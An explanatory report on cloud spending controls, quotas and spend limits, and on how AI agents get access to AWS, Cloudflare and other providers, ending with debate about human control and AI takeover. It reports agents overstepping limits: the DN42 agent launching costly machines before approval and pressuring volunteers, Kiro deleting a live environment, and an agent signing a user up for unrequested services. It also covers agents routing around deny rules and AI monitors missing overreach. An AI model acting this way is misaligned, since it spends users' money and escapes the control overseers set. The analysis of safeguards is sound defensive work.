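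Political cases go to senior people and take longer. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS gave Parler, a social network popular with Trump supporters, about a day's notice before suspending its account. For several weeks, AWS had been sending Parler examples of posts that encouraged violence. In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. About seven weeks later, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services. Microsoft said it had examined its own business records, not the customer's data.

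Abuse staff can see bills, traffic and complaints, but they don't normally read what is on a customer's machines, which limits what they can find. Spam and attacks reach other people, who complain. Training a dangerous AI model on rented GPUs affects nobody else while it is happening, so nobody complains, and the machines look as busy as any other customer's. A human reviewer might ask about it at the quota or contract stage, but after that the provider would probably need a tip-off to find out.

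Providers can also suspend legitimate customers by mistake. A suspension can take down a whole business, and the owner then has to persuade a support team that may be slow to answer to restore the account. Suspending accounts more readily would catch more abuse but also harm more legitimate customers.

### Human decisions by size of request

The table covers customers with a working account and no restrictions on what they may rent. The waits are approximate, and all depend on free capacity.

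| Request | Route that needs no staff | Human decisions at the provider | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary server | On-demand launch | None, unless the account has an unusually low quota | About a minute |
| One eight-GPU server | A Capacity Block at AWS, or calendar mode at Google | Support staff may decide on the quota if the customer wants the server on demand | From 30 minutes for a block; often days for a quota |
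| A hundred eight-GPU servers | Several Capacity Blocks at AWS, paid in advance | Support staff decide on an on-demand quota; sales and finance staff decide on a long reservation | From 30 minutes for blocks, if AWS has enough; otherwise days to months |
| A frontier training cluster, with perhaps 100,000 chips | None | Sales staff and lawyers negotiate, finance staff judge the customer's credit, and executives decide who gets the capacity | Months, or years if the provider still has to build the data centre |

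## What stops the spending once credentials work?

A company that signed a purchase order for a $7,000 server knew the full price before the machine arrived, but one that starts an EC2 machine knows only the hourly price and pays for as long as it runs. Most customers of the big cloud providers can't set a spending limit that stops everything. They can set up a warning, or software that reacts to one, but both rely on cost figures that may be a day old. AWS and Google Cloud introduced real limits in 2026, but both have large gaps.

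### How use becomes a bill

Metering means recording what each customer uses so that the provider can charge for it. EC2 counts the seconds each machine runs, while other AWS services count stored gigabytes, requests and data sent out to the internet. Billing software then collects these records, multiplies each quantity by its price, and applies discounts and credits.

Cloud spending takes hours to show up in billing data. AWS updates its billing data at least once a day, and AWS Budgets, the tool that compares spending with a target, refreshes up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart. These figures come from AWS's documentation, as quoted by Logan Kelly in a piece for Waxell, a company that sells controls for AI agents and profits if customers worry about the delay. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* says that detailed costs usually appear within a day but sometimes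 take longer.

The delay hardly matters when somebody forgets about one small machine, which at EC2's original price of 10 cents an hour costs $2.40 a day. It matters much more when a program can start a hundred large machines in a few minutes. The audit log would show those launches almost at once, so a customer can see what has started long before seeing what it costs.

### Alerts, budget actions and spend limits

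Suppose a customer sets a monthly budget of $100, and at nine in the morning a faulty script starts 20 machines that cost $2 an hour each. The cost data next updates at five in the afternoon, when the machines have already cost $320. The control the customer chose determines what happens then.

- With an alert, the customer gets an email. The machines go on costing $40 an hour until somebody reads it and does something.
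- With a budget action, AWS's software carries out a step that the customer picked beforehand. AWS's *Document history* dates this feature to about October 2020. An action can attach a permission policy that blocks new launches, which would prevent a 21st machine but leave the first 20 running. It can also stop particular machines, but the customer has to list them in advance, and these ones didn't exist yet.
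- With a spend limit, the provider stops everything the limit covers, including machines that nobody listed.

Even a spend limit would act late here if it relied on the same data. Providers differ on who then pays the extra $220.

### Why providers avoided a hard stop

Customers asked for a hard stop for years. Providers had several reasons not to build one, and most of them are respectable.

The main argument against a hard spending cap is that reaching it causes an outage. An online shop might hit its cap on the busiest day of the year and lose far more in sales than it saves in charges. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, replies that most businesses and individuals would rather have errors than a surprise bill of over $10,000. That is surely true of hobbyists and probably of small firms, but not of a payment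 company that loses more than that in a few minutes of downtime. Willison would let such a company tick a box to remove the cap.

Stored data also makes spending hard to stop, because a disk costs money even when every machine is off. A stop that ended all charges would have to delete the customer's files, so a customer could lose a database over a $5 overrun.

Providers also can't calculate the total cost of a launch in advance, because the request has no end date. AWS can refuse a request when it knows the price beforehand. For example, Amazon Braket, its service for renting quantum computers, charges partly by how many times a task repeats a measurement. AWS says a spending limit there prevents a task that would exceed it from running.

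The cost data can also be wrong. On 16 July 2026, a configuration change broke the unit conversions in AWS's billing software, and some customers saw estimates of more than a quadrillion dollars. The Stack (2026) reports that AWS's internal alarms detected the error within eight minutes but neither halted the calculation nor alerted an engineer. Customers told AWS about it four and a half hours later. By then, false budget alerts had gone out. One customer, quoted in The Next Web's *An AWS billing bug sent users estimated charges*, panicked and deleted everything in the account. A hard stop connected to those estimates could have shut down many healthy businesses.

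A less flattering explanation is that providers earn money from use their customers never intended, though they do refund some of it. Willison (2024) describes how Maciej Pocwierz created a storage area whose name happened to match a placeholder in a widely used program. It received 100 million requests in a day, and AWS charged $5 per million even for requests it had refused. AWS's support staff refunded the bill as an exception, so other customers couldn't count on a refund.

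These are good reasons not to force a hard stop on a hospital, but they are weak grounds for refusing one to a student who asks for it. AWS was already willing to cut off customers when it was paying for their use. Its free plan, which AWS (2025) introduced with up to $200 of credits, ends after six months or when the credits run out.

### AWS's spend limits

AWS announced spend limits for paying customers on 16 September 2026 as part of its new sign-up process, so only a limited number of customers can use them yet. Each limit applies to one project, which contains one AWS account in the new arrangement, and a customer can set limits on up to ten projects. *How to Cap AWS Spending When AWS Has No Hard Limit*, published by the consultancy Convective on 4 December, still says that AWS doesn't sell a hard limit for an account, which seems to be right for most existing customers.

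The lowest limit AWS accepts is $20 a month or its conservative estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is higher. The estimate accounts for machines already running and the previous month's use, so someone with many machines running has to shut some down before setting a low limit. AWS sets this minimum so that ordinary changes in spending don't trigger a shutdown. The limit covers charges before tax and ignores credits.

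The project's owner gets notices at 50%, 75% and 90% of the limit, and another if the project looks likely to reach it within ten days. The owner can also turn on three controls that act earlier. Take a new project with a limit of $200 that spends a steady $10 a day, so that it would reach the limit on day 20:

1. Around day 13, AWS blocks new launches, using a deny rule set above the account level. Machines that are already running carry on, but autoscaling can't add more.
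2. Around day 15, AWS pauses idle resources. An ordinary EC2 machine counts as idle if its processor has stayed below 5% and it has handled less than 5 MB of network traffic a day for 14 days.
3. Around day 16, AWS pauses whatever costs the most, even if it is busy.
4. On day 20, if the spending has continued, AWS stops everything in the project.

Each control cuts spending, so a project that uses all three may never reach the full stop. In the "pause" on day 16, AWS copies the machine's disks and then terminates the machine, so the customer has to start a new one from the copies. On Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, this kind of control can delete the weights of a customer's customised model, which the customer must then train again.

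After a full stop, the owner can reactivate the project by raising the limit, though some machines may need restarting by hand. If nobody acts within 90 days, AWS permanently deletes the project's data. This solves the problem of stored data, but an owner who misses the emails may lose data they wanted to keep.

The early controls suit spending that rises gradually over weeks. If a project jumps from $10 a day to $5,000, it will reach the limit within hours, so the customer won't get seven days' warning. AWS's instructions give no figure for how quickly the full stop takes effect. But they describe the limit as the most a customer will pay and mention "usage that was not charged" in a paused project. AWS apparently absorbs the excess, in which case the customer wouldn't pay more because of a slow stop.

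The limit is only as secure as the owner's login. Other people with access to the project can see it but not change it. AWS says the owner can remove it at any time, so an AI agent with the owner's access presumably could too.

### Google Cloud and Azure

Google began with its Gemini models, introducing monthly spending limits for developers in March 2026, seven months after a billing bug showed some of them charges above $70,000 for services they had never used, according to PPC Land (2026). Wider "spend caps" followed in July and are now generally available, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026).

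Each cap covers one service in one Google Cloud project, and only four services are eligible. Two provide AI models and agents, and the other two run a customer's code without the customer managing any machines. Virtual machines aren't eligible, so a script that starts a hundred of them won't trigger a cap.

To enforce the cap faster, Google Cloud uses estimates at list price rather than final figures. In a *Feature Request* on Google's forum, a user put the delay for Gemini at about ten minutes and called it an unacceptable risk, since a program stuck in a loop could spend thousands of dollars in that time. Ten minutes is still far better than a day, but Google bills the customer for any spending above the cap during the delay, and advises setting the cap a little low to allow for it.

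Google doesn't delete anything when a cap takes effect, and it reopens the service at the start of the next month. If nobody has fixed the faulty program by then, the program can spend another month's budget.

Microsoft has had a hard spending limit on Azure for much longer, but mainly for customers using credit from Microsoft. Free accounts and some subscriptions with monthly credits, such as those for students and developers, come with a limit equal to the credit. Pay-as-you-go customers don't get this limit. They can set budgets, which send alerts and can trigger a program they have written to shut down services.

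| | AWS spend limit | Google Cloud spend cap | Azure spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Some customers on the new sign-up process, with a paid plan | Customers who buy directly from Google | Customers on free or credit-based plans |
| Amount | $20 a month or more | The customer's choice | The credit |
| Stops virtual machines? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How service resumes | The owner raises the limit | Automatically the next month | New credit arrives, or the customer removes the limit |

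### The DN42 agent

DN42 is a private network that hobbyists run to practise the techniques internet providers use. On 9 May 2026 an account named JertLinc3522 appeared on its registration site. It introduced itself as "a friendly AI agent" and asked an administrator to sign it up so that it could index the network. Its user had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. The network engineer Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*.

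The volunteers told the agent to read the registration guide and to get its owner's permission to write the necessary code. It came back the same day with a plan to scan a huge block of addresses every hour. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post that draws on Lan Tian's account and was partly written by an AI, reports that the agent wanted five m8g.12xlarge machines with 48 vCPUs each. Together they could send 100 gigabits a second, at least a hundred times as fast as members' own connections.

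The plan could never have worked, because the block holds about 10^36 addresses. One member roughly estimated that scanning a single subnet of the usual size would take around a thousand years, and the block contains about 7 × 10^16 such subnets. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that members thought a sensible version of the job would fit on a server costing $5 a month.

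The agent started its machines before anyone had accepted the plan. It then cited the cost to hurry the volunteers, telling them the machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". By then, the volunteers had tacitly agreed to waste its time and its owner's money. They gave it calculations to do, asked for an opt-out procedure, and sent it to a web page of random words, which it recognised as useless.

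After about a day, the operator shut the agent down, writing that "the cost too high and much charges on card". About an hour later, an email to the DN42 mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The members refused. The operator later said that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894 and that the agent had caused the charges by repeatedly deploying the same template.

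The template was for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool. As with Terraform, applying a template again normally changes nothing, but CloudFormation can also build a separate set of resources from the same file. The agent presumably did this, so each attempt would have added five more machines, along with load balancers (which share traffic between machines) and Lambda functions.

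The size of the bill, the reduction and the cause are known only from the operator, who was asking for money. Kelly found that the original request can't be read without a login and that the email is missing from the public archive. Lan Tian's post gives the total as $6,531.30 in one place and $6,531.10 in another.

The arithmetic at least fits with duplication. AWS's list price for an m8g.12xlarge in northern Virginia has been about $2.15 an hour:

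```
5 machines × 24 hours × $2.15 = $258
```

That is 4% of the reported bill, so about $6,270 came from something else. If it all came from duplicate machines, the agent would have needed about 127 running for the full day, or 25 copies of the original five. One DN42 member mentioned "30 aws servers" in an offhand remark, but those would have cost only about $1,550. Outgoing data could explain much of the rest. AWS charges up to 9 cents per gigabyte for it, so five machines sending at full speed would cost nearly $4,000 an hour. A section of Lan Tian's post is titled "Wasting AWS Egress Traffic", egress being data that leaves the cloud. Without an itemised bill, it is impossible to tell how much duplicate machines and outgoing data each contributed.

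Five of these machines use 240 vCPUs, far more than a new account's quota normally allows. Either this account had a history of heavy use, or somebody had already got its quota raised.

### What would have stopped the agent

A bill of $6,531 over 24 hours averages $272 an hour. At that rate, this is roughly what the operator would have owed by the time each control acted:

| Control | When it acts | Charges by then |
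|---|---|---|
| Permission policy that blocks large machines | At the first launch | Nothing |
| Quota below 48 vCPUs | At the first launch | Nothing |
| Alert on launches in the audit log | After ten minutes, say | $45 |
| Budget alert or budget action | After 8 to 24 hours | $2,200 to $6,500 |
| AWS spend limit, not yet on sale in May | Unclear | Apparently no more than the limit |
| Charges on the operator's card | After about a day | $6,531 |

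The real charges probably rose as the copies multiplied, so early controls would have saved more than the table suggests. An alert on launches also works only if someone is awake to read it or a program can shut the machines down.

Outsiders don't know whether the operator had set up any alerts, so Kelly declines to treat the case as a failure of AWS's tools, which seems right. A charge to the operator's card did raise the alarm. AWS normally bills monthly but can charge sooner when it doubts it will be paid, so the operator may well have been alerted by a precaution that protects Amazon.

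The operator proposed to start again with a smaller agent, a restricted AWS key and a limit on scanning speed. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* objects that the real lesson is that a person must supervise the spending. But a key that couldn't launch machines would have prevented the whole bill without supervision. The objection is stronger for agents that need to launch machines. A permission policy doesn't track how much an agent has already spent, and a hundred small machines can cost as much as one large one.

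### Larger bills

Quotas on machines don't limit spending on AI models, which customers pay for by the amount of text processed. InfoQ reports on a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. Attackers took access keys from one of its EC2 machines and ran up $14,000 in a day using Anthropic's Claude models on Bedrock. The agency had built a chatbot on Haiku, a cheap version of Claude, and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys allowed full access to Bedrock, where AWS had made every model available by default. A policy that permitted only Haiku would have made the theft much less profitable. *AWS re:Invent* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AWS has since announced spending caps for Bedrock.

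Amazon has had the same trouble with its own staff. It spent $1.8 million on a failed attempt to have Claude match up details about authors, as Tom's Hardware's *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task* reports from internal documents described by the *Financial Times*. The project went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000. Nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to Udinmwen's *Amazon admits it accidentally shelled out $1.8 million for Claude* (2026).

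Slow billing data can't explain an overrun that large. If the project spent evenly over 150 days, it spent $12,000 a day and used up its budget in about 16 days. An alert that arrived a day late would have cost Amazon $12,000. Amazon overspent by the other $1.6 million because nobody had set an alert, or because no alert reached anyone who acted on it.

Amazon had also been encouraging staff to use AI. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* says the company kept a leaderboard of employees' AI use and scrapped it after people inflated their numbers. Amazon's engineers are now building automatic caps on what a project can spend. Futurism repeats a claim that an unnamed company spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it hadn't set usage limits for its employees, but the only source is an unnamed consultant.

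## What changes when the caller is an AI agent?

EC2 starts machines for an AI agent on the same terms as for any other caller with a working key. Until recently, a person usually had to do some setup first, such as opening the account, entering a card number, creating a key and giving the agent access to it. During 2026, cloud companies automated much of that setup.

They did so because they want agents' business. "We think about agents as the customers," AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, told Furrier (2026) in *AWS CEO Matt Garman reveals the next cloud platform shift*. A human analyst sends a query, reads the result and decides what to ask next, while an agent can send thousands of queries at once and follow up on any gaps as soon as the answers arrive. Garman says agents want computing "in milliseconds". A person starting machines at the analyst's pace might notice a mistake after the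 second or third, but an agent may have started hundreds by then.

### The AWS MCP Server

Agents often use outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers an agent a list of tools it can call. AWS released a preview of its own MCP server in November 2025 and the full version in May 2026. Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for a machine to test a website on:

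1. The agent searches AWS's current documentation with one of the server's tools.
2. It passes the command it wants to run to another tool, named `call_aws`.
3. A small program on the user's computer signs the request with the user's credentials and forwards it to AWS.
4. The MCP server makes the API call and returns the result to the agent.

According to AWS, `call_aws` can carry out more than 15,000 different API operations. It has the user's permissions, so an agent working for an administrator can do nearly everything the administrator can. A third tool lets the agent write a short Python script that makes a series of API calls. The script runs on AWS's computers and can't access the user's files, but it also has the user's permissions, so a single tool call could start machines in a loop.

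The server is free, and customers pay for what the agent creates. Since June, AWS (2026) has offered a command that installs the server and its instructions in several popular coding agents at once.

AWS justifies all this by saying that agents were already using its cloud badly. They relied on knowledge that was months out of date and wrote permission policies "far broader than necessary". Access to current documentation should help with the outdated knowledge. The overly broad policies are a more awkward problem, because an agent may be writing rules that later apply to itself or to other agents.

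### Telling an agent from its user

An administrator can give an agent fewer permissions than the person it works for. AWS labels requests that arrive through its MCP server, and a permission policy can check for the label. This rule stops an agent from launching machines through the server, while the engineer who uses the agent can still launch them by hand:

```
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
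  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" }
  }
}
```

A stricter version gives the agent read-only access. AWS also counts the server's calls separately from calls people make directly, which helps auditors.

The rule has a large gap because most coding agents can also run commands on the user's computer, where AWS's ordinary command-line program uses the same credentials. A request sent that way has no label, so EC2 treats it as the engineer's own. AWS notes that agents tend to use the command line when they build infrastructure. An agent might get around the rule without any bad intent, by trying the MCP server, getting an error and moving on to the next method that works.

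Giving the agent its own credentials closes the gap, as long as the agent can't also access the engineer's. In December 2026 AWS previewed a way to do this on a large scale, which KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* calls per-agent identities. Programs that used to share one role can each have their own identity, which AWS issues after checking the environment the program is running in against a template. 林 (2026) reports in the Taiwanese news article *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證* that one form of the credentials lasts at most an hour and another lasts 12 hours by default.

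The preview works with agents that run on certain AWS services, including AgentCore, which AWS built to run agents. It doesn't cover a coding agent on someone's laptop, so for now that agent will probably keep using its owner's credentials.

"An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions," said Neha Rungta, a director of applied science at AWS (quoted in Albertson, 2026, *Agents at the center*). AWS's new Greenlight service is meant to help by proving mathematically that specific rules about an agent hold. A proof is stronger than a test because it covers every case, including those nobody thought to try. But a proof can't show whether the company chose the right rules. For example, Greenlight could in principle prove that an agent can never start more than 400 machines when the company meant to set the limit at 40.

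### Opening an account through Stripe

Cloudflare, which hosts websites and runs customers' code on its network, began letting agents open accounts on 30 April 2026. It designed the system with the payments company Stripe. An agent can start with no Cloudflare account and finish with a working website at a new address. Cloudflare (2026) divides the process into three parts:

- Discovery. The agent runs a command that returns a catalogue of services, then picks the ones that suit the user's request. The user doesn't need to know what any of them are.
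- Authorisation. The user has already logged in to Stripe, which vouches for the user's identity. If there is no Cloudflare account under that email address, Cloudflare creates one and sends back credentials for the agent to use. If there is one, the user has to approve access to it in a browser.
- Payment. Stripe sends Cloudflare a token that it can charge, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with any one provider.

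A person still has to log in to Stripe, accept Cloudflare's terms and add a payment method if Stripe doesn't have one. InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy* says a person must also decide whether to merge the agent's code into the main version of the program. That is good practice among programmers, but Cloudflare doesn't list it as a condition.

The default $100 monthly limit is sensible for a hobbyist, but it applies to each provider separately. Stripe's catalogue lists several dozen providers, so an agent using 30 of them could spend $3,000 a month without anyone raising a limit. Patrick Hughes, a developer quoted by InfoQ, imagines an agent that keeps retrying a failed request and turns a $5 task into a $400 bill overnight. With only one provider involved, the default limit should hold that loss to $100. Hughes also recommends giving every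 purchase a unique identifier, like the one that stops EC2 from repeating a launch.

A spending limit doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing if the price is within the limit. In Cloudflare's demonstration video, as a viewer pointed out, the user asks for the address superseal.club and the agent gets superseal.cc. Domain registrations are usually hard to reverse. The mistake probably cost very little here, but it would matter more to a company that had already printed the intended address on its packaging.

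Other critics worried about fraud, since automated sign-up would also make it easier for criminals to open accounts. Cloudflare relies on Stripe to know who the user is, but says any platform with signed-in users could take over that role. The quality of the check will then depend on how carefully each platform checks its own users. Cloudflare asks interested platforms to get in touch, and presumably rejects some.

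Users have also had trouble with accounts that one company opened for them at another. InfoQ quotes a complaint that customers of the hosting firm Fly.io could only go through Fly.io to reach the accounts automatically created for them at Sentry, an error-tracking service. Stripe says its system puts everything in accounts the user owns, which would avoid the problem.

### Opening an AWS account from a coding agent

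In May 2026, InfoQ reported that AWS, Azure and Google Cloud all still needed a person to create an account. By November, an agent could at least begin the process at AWS. On 24 November, Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS, published a post titled "I Let Claude ...".

In *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP*, Ganglani (2026) reports that Gaonkar asked Claude Code to set up AWS, and the agent used a tool on the MCP server to start the new sign-up process. AWS created a project with its own account, and the command-line program passed temporary credentials to the agent, which could then start deploying. Nobody had to create a root user or copy a secret key. Ganglani, who is otherwise critical, credits AWS for this because people often leak such keys.

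Ganglani reports that the account came with $100 of credit and needed no card until Gaonkar chose to upgrade. This fits AWS's documentation, but other customers may need a card at sign-up. AWS says it "might request payment information" at that point, and customers who aren't eligible for the free plan must provide it and go straight onto the paid plan.

The same documentation gives the sign-up steps for a person at a browser and doesn't mention agents. According to an older AWS page, in the edition for China, nobody can create a standalone account by API or command line. Most likely, the agent opens the sign-up process and a person completes it in a browser. An agent that controlled the user's browser and email could perhaps complete those steps too, but it would be acting as the user, and AWS doesn't describe that route.

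Ganglani's best objection is that an account opened this way starts outside the employer's organisation, so the deny rules the company sets above the account level don't apply to it. Employees could already open accounts with their own cards, but it took some effort, and they generally knew they were doing it. Now an engineer who asks an agent to put a prototype online may end up with company data in an account the security team doesn't know about.

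Ganglani also asks who approved the spending. Nobody needs to approve anything on the free plan. The upgrade to the paid plan is the decision that matters, because it can't be reversed and applies to all of the customer's projects. AWS doesn't make customers set a spend limit when they upgrade.

### How long one consent lasts

A coding tool connected to one of these new AWS projects gets access for 12 hours at a time. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* explains that a login command then renews the access. The command opens a browser window, but the user doesn't have to do anything in it. Somebody has to grant access again after 90 days, so one decision can cover 180 periods of 12 hours.

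AWS's instructions for coding agents, in the copy on the directory skills.sh, add a smaller check by telling the agent to ask the user before it runs the login command and to wait for an answer (AWS, 2026). This check depends on the agent following a text file, and AWS's servers can't tell whether it asked.

The credentials change every 15 minutes, which comes to 8,640 sets over the 90 days. This protects the user against thieves, because a stolen copy soon stops working, but it adds no supervision of the agent, which gets each new set automatically.

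| Route | What a person still does | How long that lasts |
|---|---|---|
| AWS MCP Server with an existing account | Creates the credentials and installs the server | As long as the credentials work, which for an ordinary secret key means until somebody cancels it |
| Coding tool connected to a new AWS project | Grants access in a browser, and agrees when the agent asks to log in | 12 hours, renewable for 90 days |
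| Cloudflare through Stripe | Logs in to Stripe, accepts the terms, adds a card if there is none, and approves access to any existing account | No stated end, though the $100 limit applies afresh each month |
| AWS sign-up started by an agent | Asks for the account, and probably completes the login, email code and contact details; supplies a card if AWS wants one | The account stays open; the agent's access presumably follows the 12-hour and 90-day rule |

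None of these consents is for a particular machine. Users may also see permission prompts from the agent's coding tool, but the cloud provider doesn't require them.

### Who is liable

The customer is liable for what the agent does. AWS's page on connecting coding tools says that users are responsible for "any actions that your AI coding tool takes on your behalf", including charges and security. The general AWS Customer Agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorised or not, unless AWS caused the problem by breaking the agreement. The list of people whose actions count includes the customer's "agents". The drafters surely meant human representatives, but the clause hardly needs that word to cover AI, since it already applies to all activity under the account.

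An AI agent can make its user responsible for cloud services the user never asked for. In *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, Smith (2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he hadn't requested. This is only an anecdote, and Solo.io sells software for controlling agents. But if the services had cost money, AWS's terms would have made Posta responsible for the bill.

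An agent can't be the customer in law, though Garman can call agents customers in a commercial sense. A contract needs parties that can hold rights and owe debts, and the law gives that status to people and organisations, not to software. An agent has no money of its own to pay a bill, and AWS couldn't sue it. AWS's agreement also requires whoever accepts it to state that they can legally enter into contracts.

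An agent that accepts a provider's terms may well bind its user to them. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, software can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what it did. The official commentary calls such software a tool of the person who uses it. Cloudflare still makes a human accept its terms, probably because a customer who clicked the button would find it harder to deny the agreement later.

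The act also lets people undo some mistakes they make when dealing with another party's software, if the software gave them no chance to correct the error. This protection covers errors by an individual and seems not to cover errors by that person's agent, so the buyer of superseal.cc would have to rely on the seller's goodwill for a refund.

At least one company has tried to treat an AI as a separate party. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount for bereaved travellers, and in 2024 the airline argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay.

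Some legal scholars, notably Shawn Bayern, have argued that American law could allow a company with no human members, run entirely by software. Other scholars dispute this. Even if Bayern is right, someone would have to set up the company, and the company would be the customer and owe AWS the money.

Users usually can't recover their losses from the company that made the AI model, because its terms prevent it. OpenAI's standard terms for individuals outside Europe, for instance, limit its liability to $100 or the previous year's fees, whichever is more. The user's best hope is that the cloud provider forgives part of the bill, as AWS reportedly did after the DN42 scan.

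### How often users approve prompts

Coding agents usually ask before they do something that could cause harm. For example, Claude Code by default asks the user before it changes a file or runs most commands. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop reading them carefully.

The prompts may still be useful despite that figure. Most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless, so even a careful user would approve most of it, and people who refuse 7% of requests are evidently reading some of them. The share of harmful requests that users approve would be a better measure, but it is much harder to collect.

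The prompts can also cover actions with little risk. When AWS demonstrated its MCP server, Claude Code asked for permission to search the documentation. A user who tires of such prompts can turn them off for a particular tool. This is fine for the documentation search, but `call_aws` is a single tool that can list, launch and delete machines. A user who turns off its prompts while the agent is listing machines has therefore also approved launches and deletions in advance, as far as the permission policies allow.

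Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In a February 2026 study of its own users, Anthropic found that newcomers let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems plausible when the user is at the screen, but it is less reassuring when an agent starts machines overnight and nobody is there to interrupt it.

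Anthropic responded by replacing many approval prompts with a second AI model that judges each action and blocks those that look dangerous. In Anthropic's tests, the system let through about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. The sample is small, and Anthropic presents the feature as safer than having no checks, but not as a substitute for careful review of important systems. The misses are a reason to keep permission policies strict, because EC2 enforces those policies even when both the user and the second model miss a problem.

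### Amazon's Kiro incident

The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system in December 2025. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. The sources said that the tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and that nobody had required a second person's approval, although AWS normally does.

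Amazon published a rebuttal the same day. It blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption was very limited. The interruption affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to study their AWS bills, in a single region, and Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem. It told the newspaper that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. Amazon denied the report of a second AWS outage involving an AI tool.

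The two accounts of the December incident are more compatible than Amazon's tone suggests. The broad permissions made the deletion possible, and Kiro's choice turned a fairly ordinary repair into a deletion. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a fault in it. Companies have long relied on that hesitation when granting broad permissions. An agent may not hesitate, so a role that was tolerable for years can become dangerous when an engineer lends it to one.

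Amazon said it had since added several safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The review brings back a second person for the kind of action that went wrong, which is roughly where the evidence on approval boards suggests a colleague is most useful. Amazon's wording refers to access, so a colleague may approve an engineer's access to a live system without reading each API call the engineer's agent then makes.

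## Does this weaken human control over which AI systems run?

People now usually approve an AI agent's access to a cloud account, not each machine it starts. Whether this still counts as human control matters in a dispute about the long-term future of AI. Some writers are reassured that people choose which AI systems to build and run, while others expect competition to make people give up that choice. Both sides say little about who rents the computers. But an AI model needs a computer to run, so the rental market is a reasonable place to check how much choice people still have.

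### Domesticated AI

In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard account, natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some kinds leave more offspring than others. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI systems may meet these conditions, but point out that dogs do too. Selection in the wild tends to favour selfish animals, but breeders can select for any traits they like, and they have made many dogs meek and obedient by deciding which ones have puppies.

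Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. For AI, they count developing, selecting, approving and releasing systems as reproduction, and in 2024 they judged that this was "fully controlled by humans". GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees, arguing that people select AI for being useful, which makes it submissive and inclined to flatter, so the likelier danger is that it will reinforce people's unrealistic or unhealthy beliefs.

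Domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe. An army could select AI systems for killing, just as some breeders select dogs for viciousness. Boudry and Friederich claim only that there is no reason for AI under human control to develop the general drive to survive and dominate that blind selection produces. Even this claim holds only if people keep control of how AI systems are copied. If the systems began to copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money, they would "go feral", and Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be a grave danger to human societies.

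### Competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to give up control willingly, a little at a time. A company that starts using AI will check its work carefully. After months or years without a serious mistake, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". The company will then give the AI vaguer goals, access to bank accounts and control over other AIs. Rivals that refuse will lose business. Eventually AIs could allocate computing to new AIs of their choosing. Hendrycks expects the ones that spread best to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread them at people's expense, whether or not they intend anything.

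*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI is selfish. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people's work, and that they will depend on it less as AI takes over. Human experts need years of training, whereas AI can be "replicated at the cost of computing resources". Companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind, and AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. In this scenario, people might keep every formal power over AI but be unable to afford the economic losses from using it.

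*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose influence. That is a large assumption for computing, because GPUs depend on power stations, chip factories and working payment systems, which a society in serious decline might not maintain.

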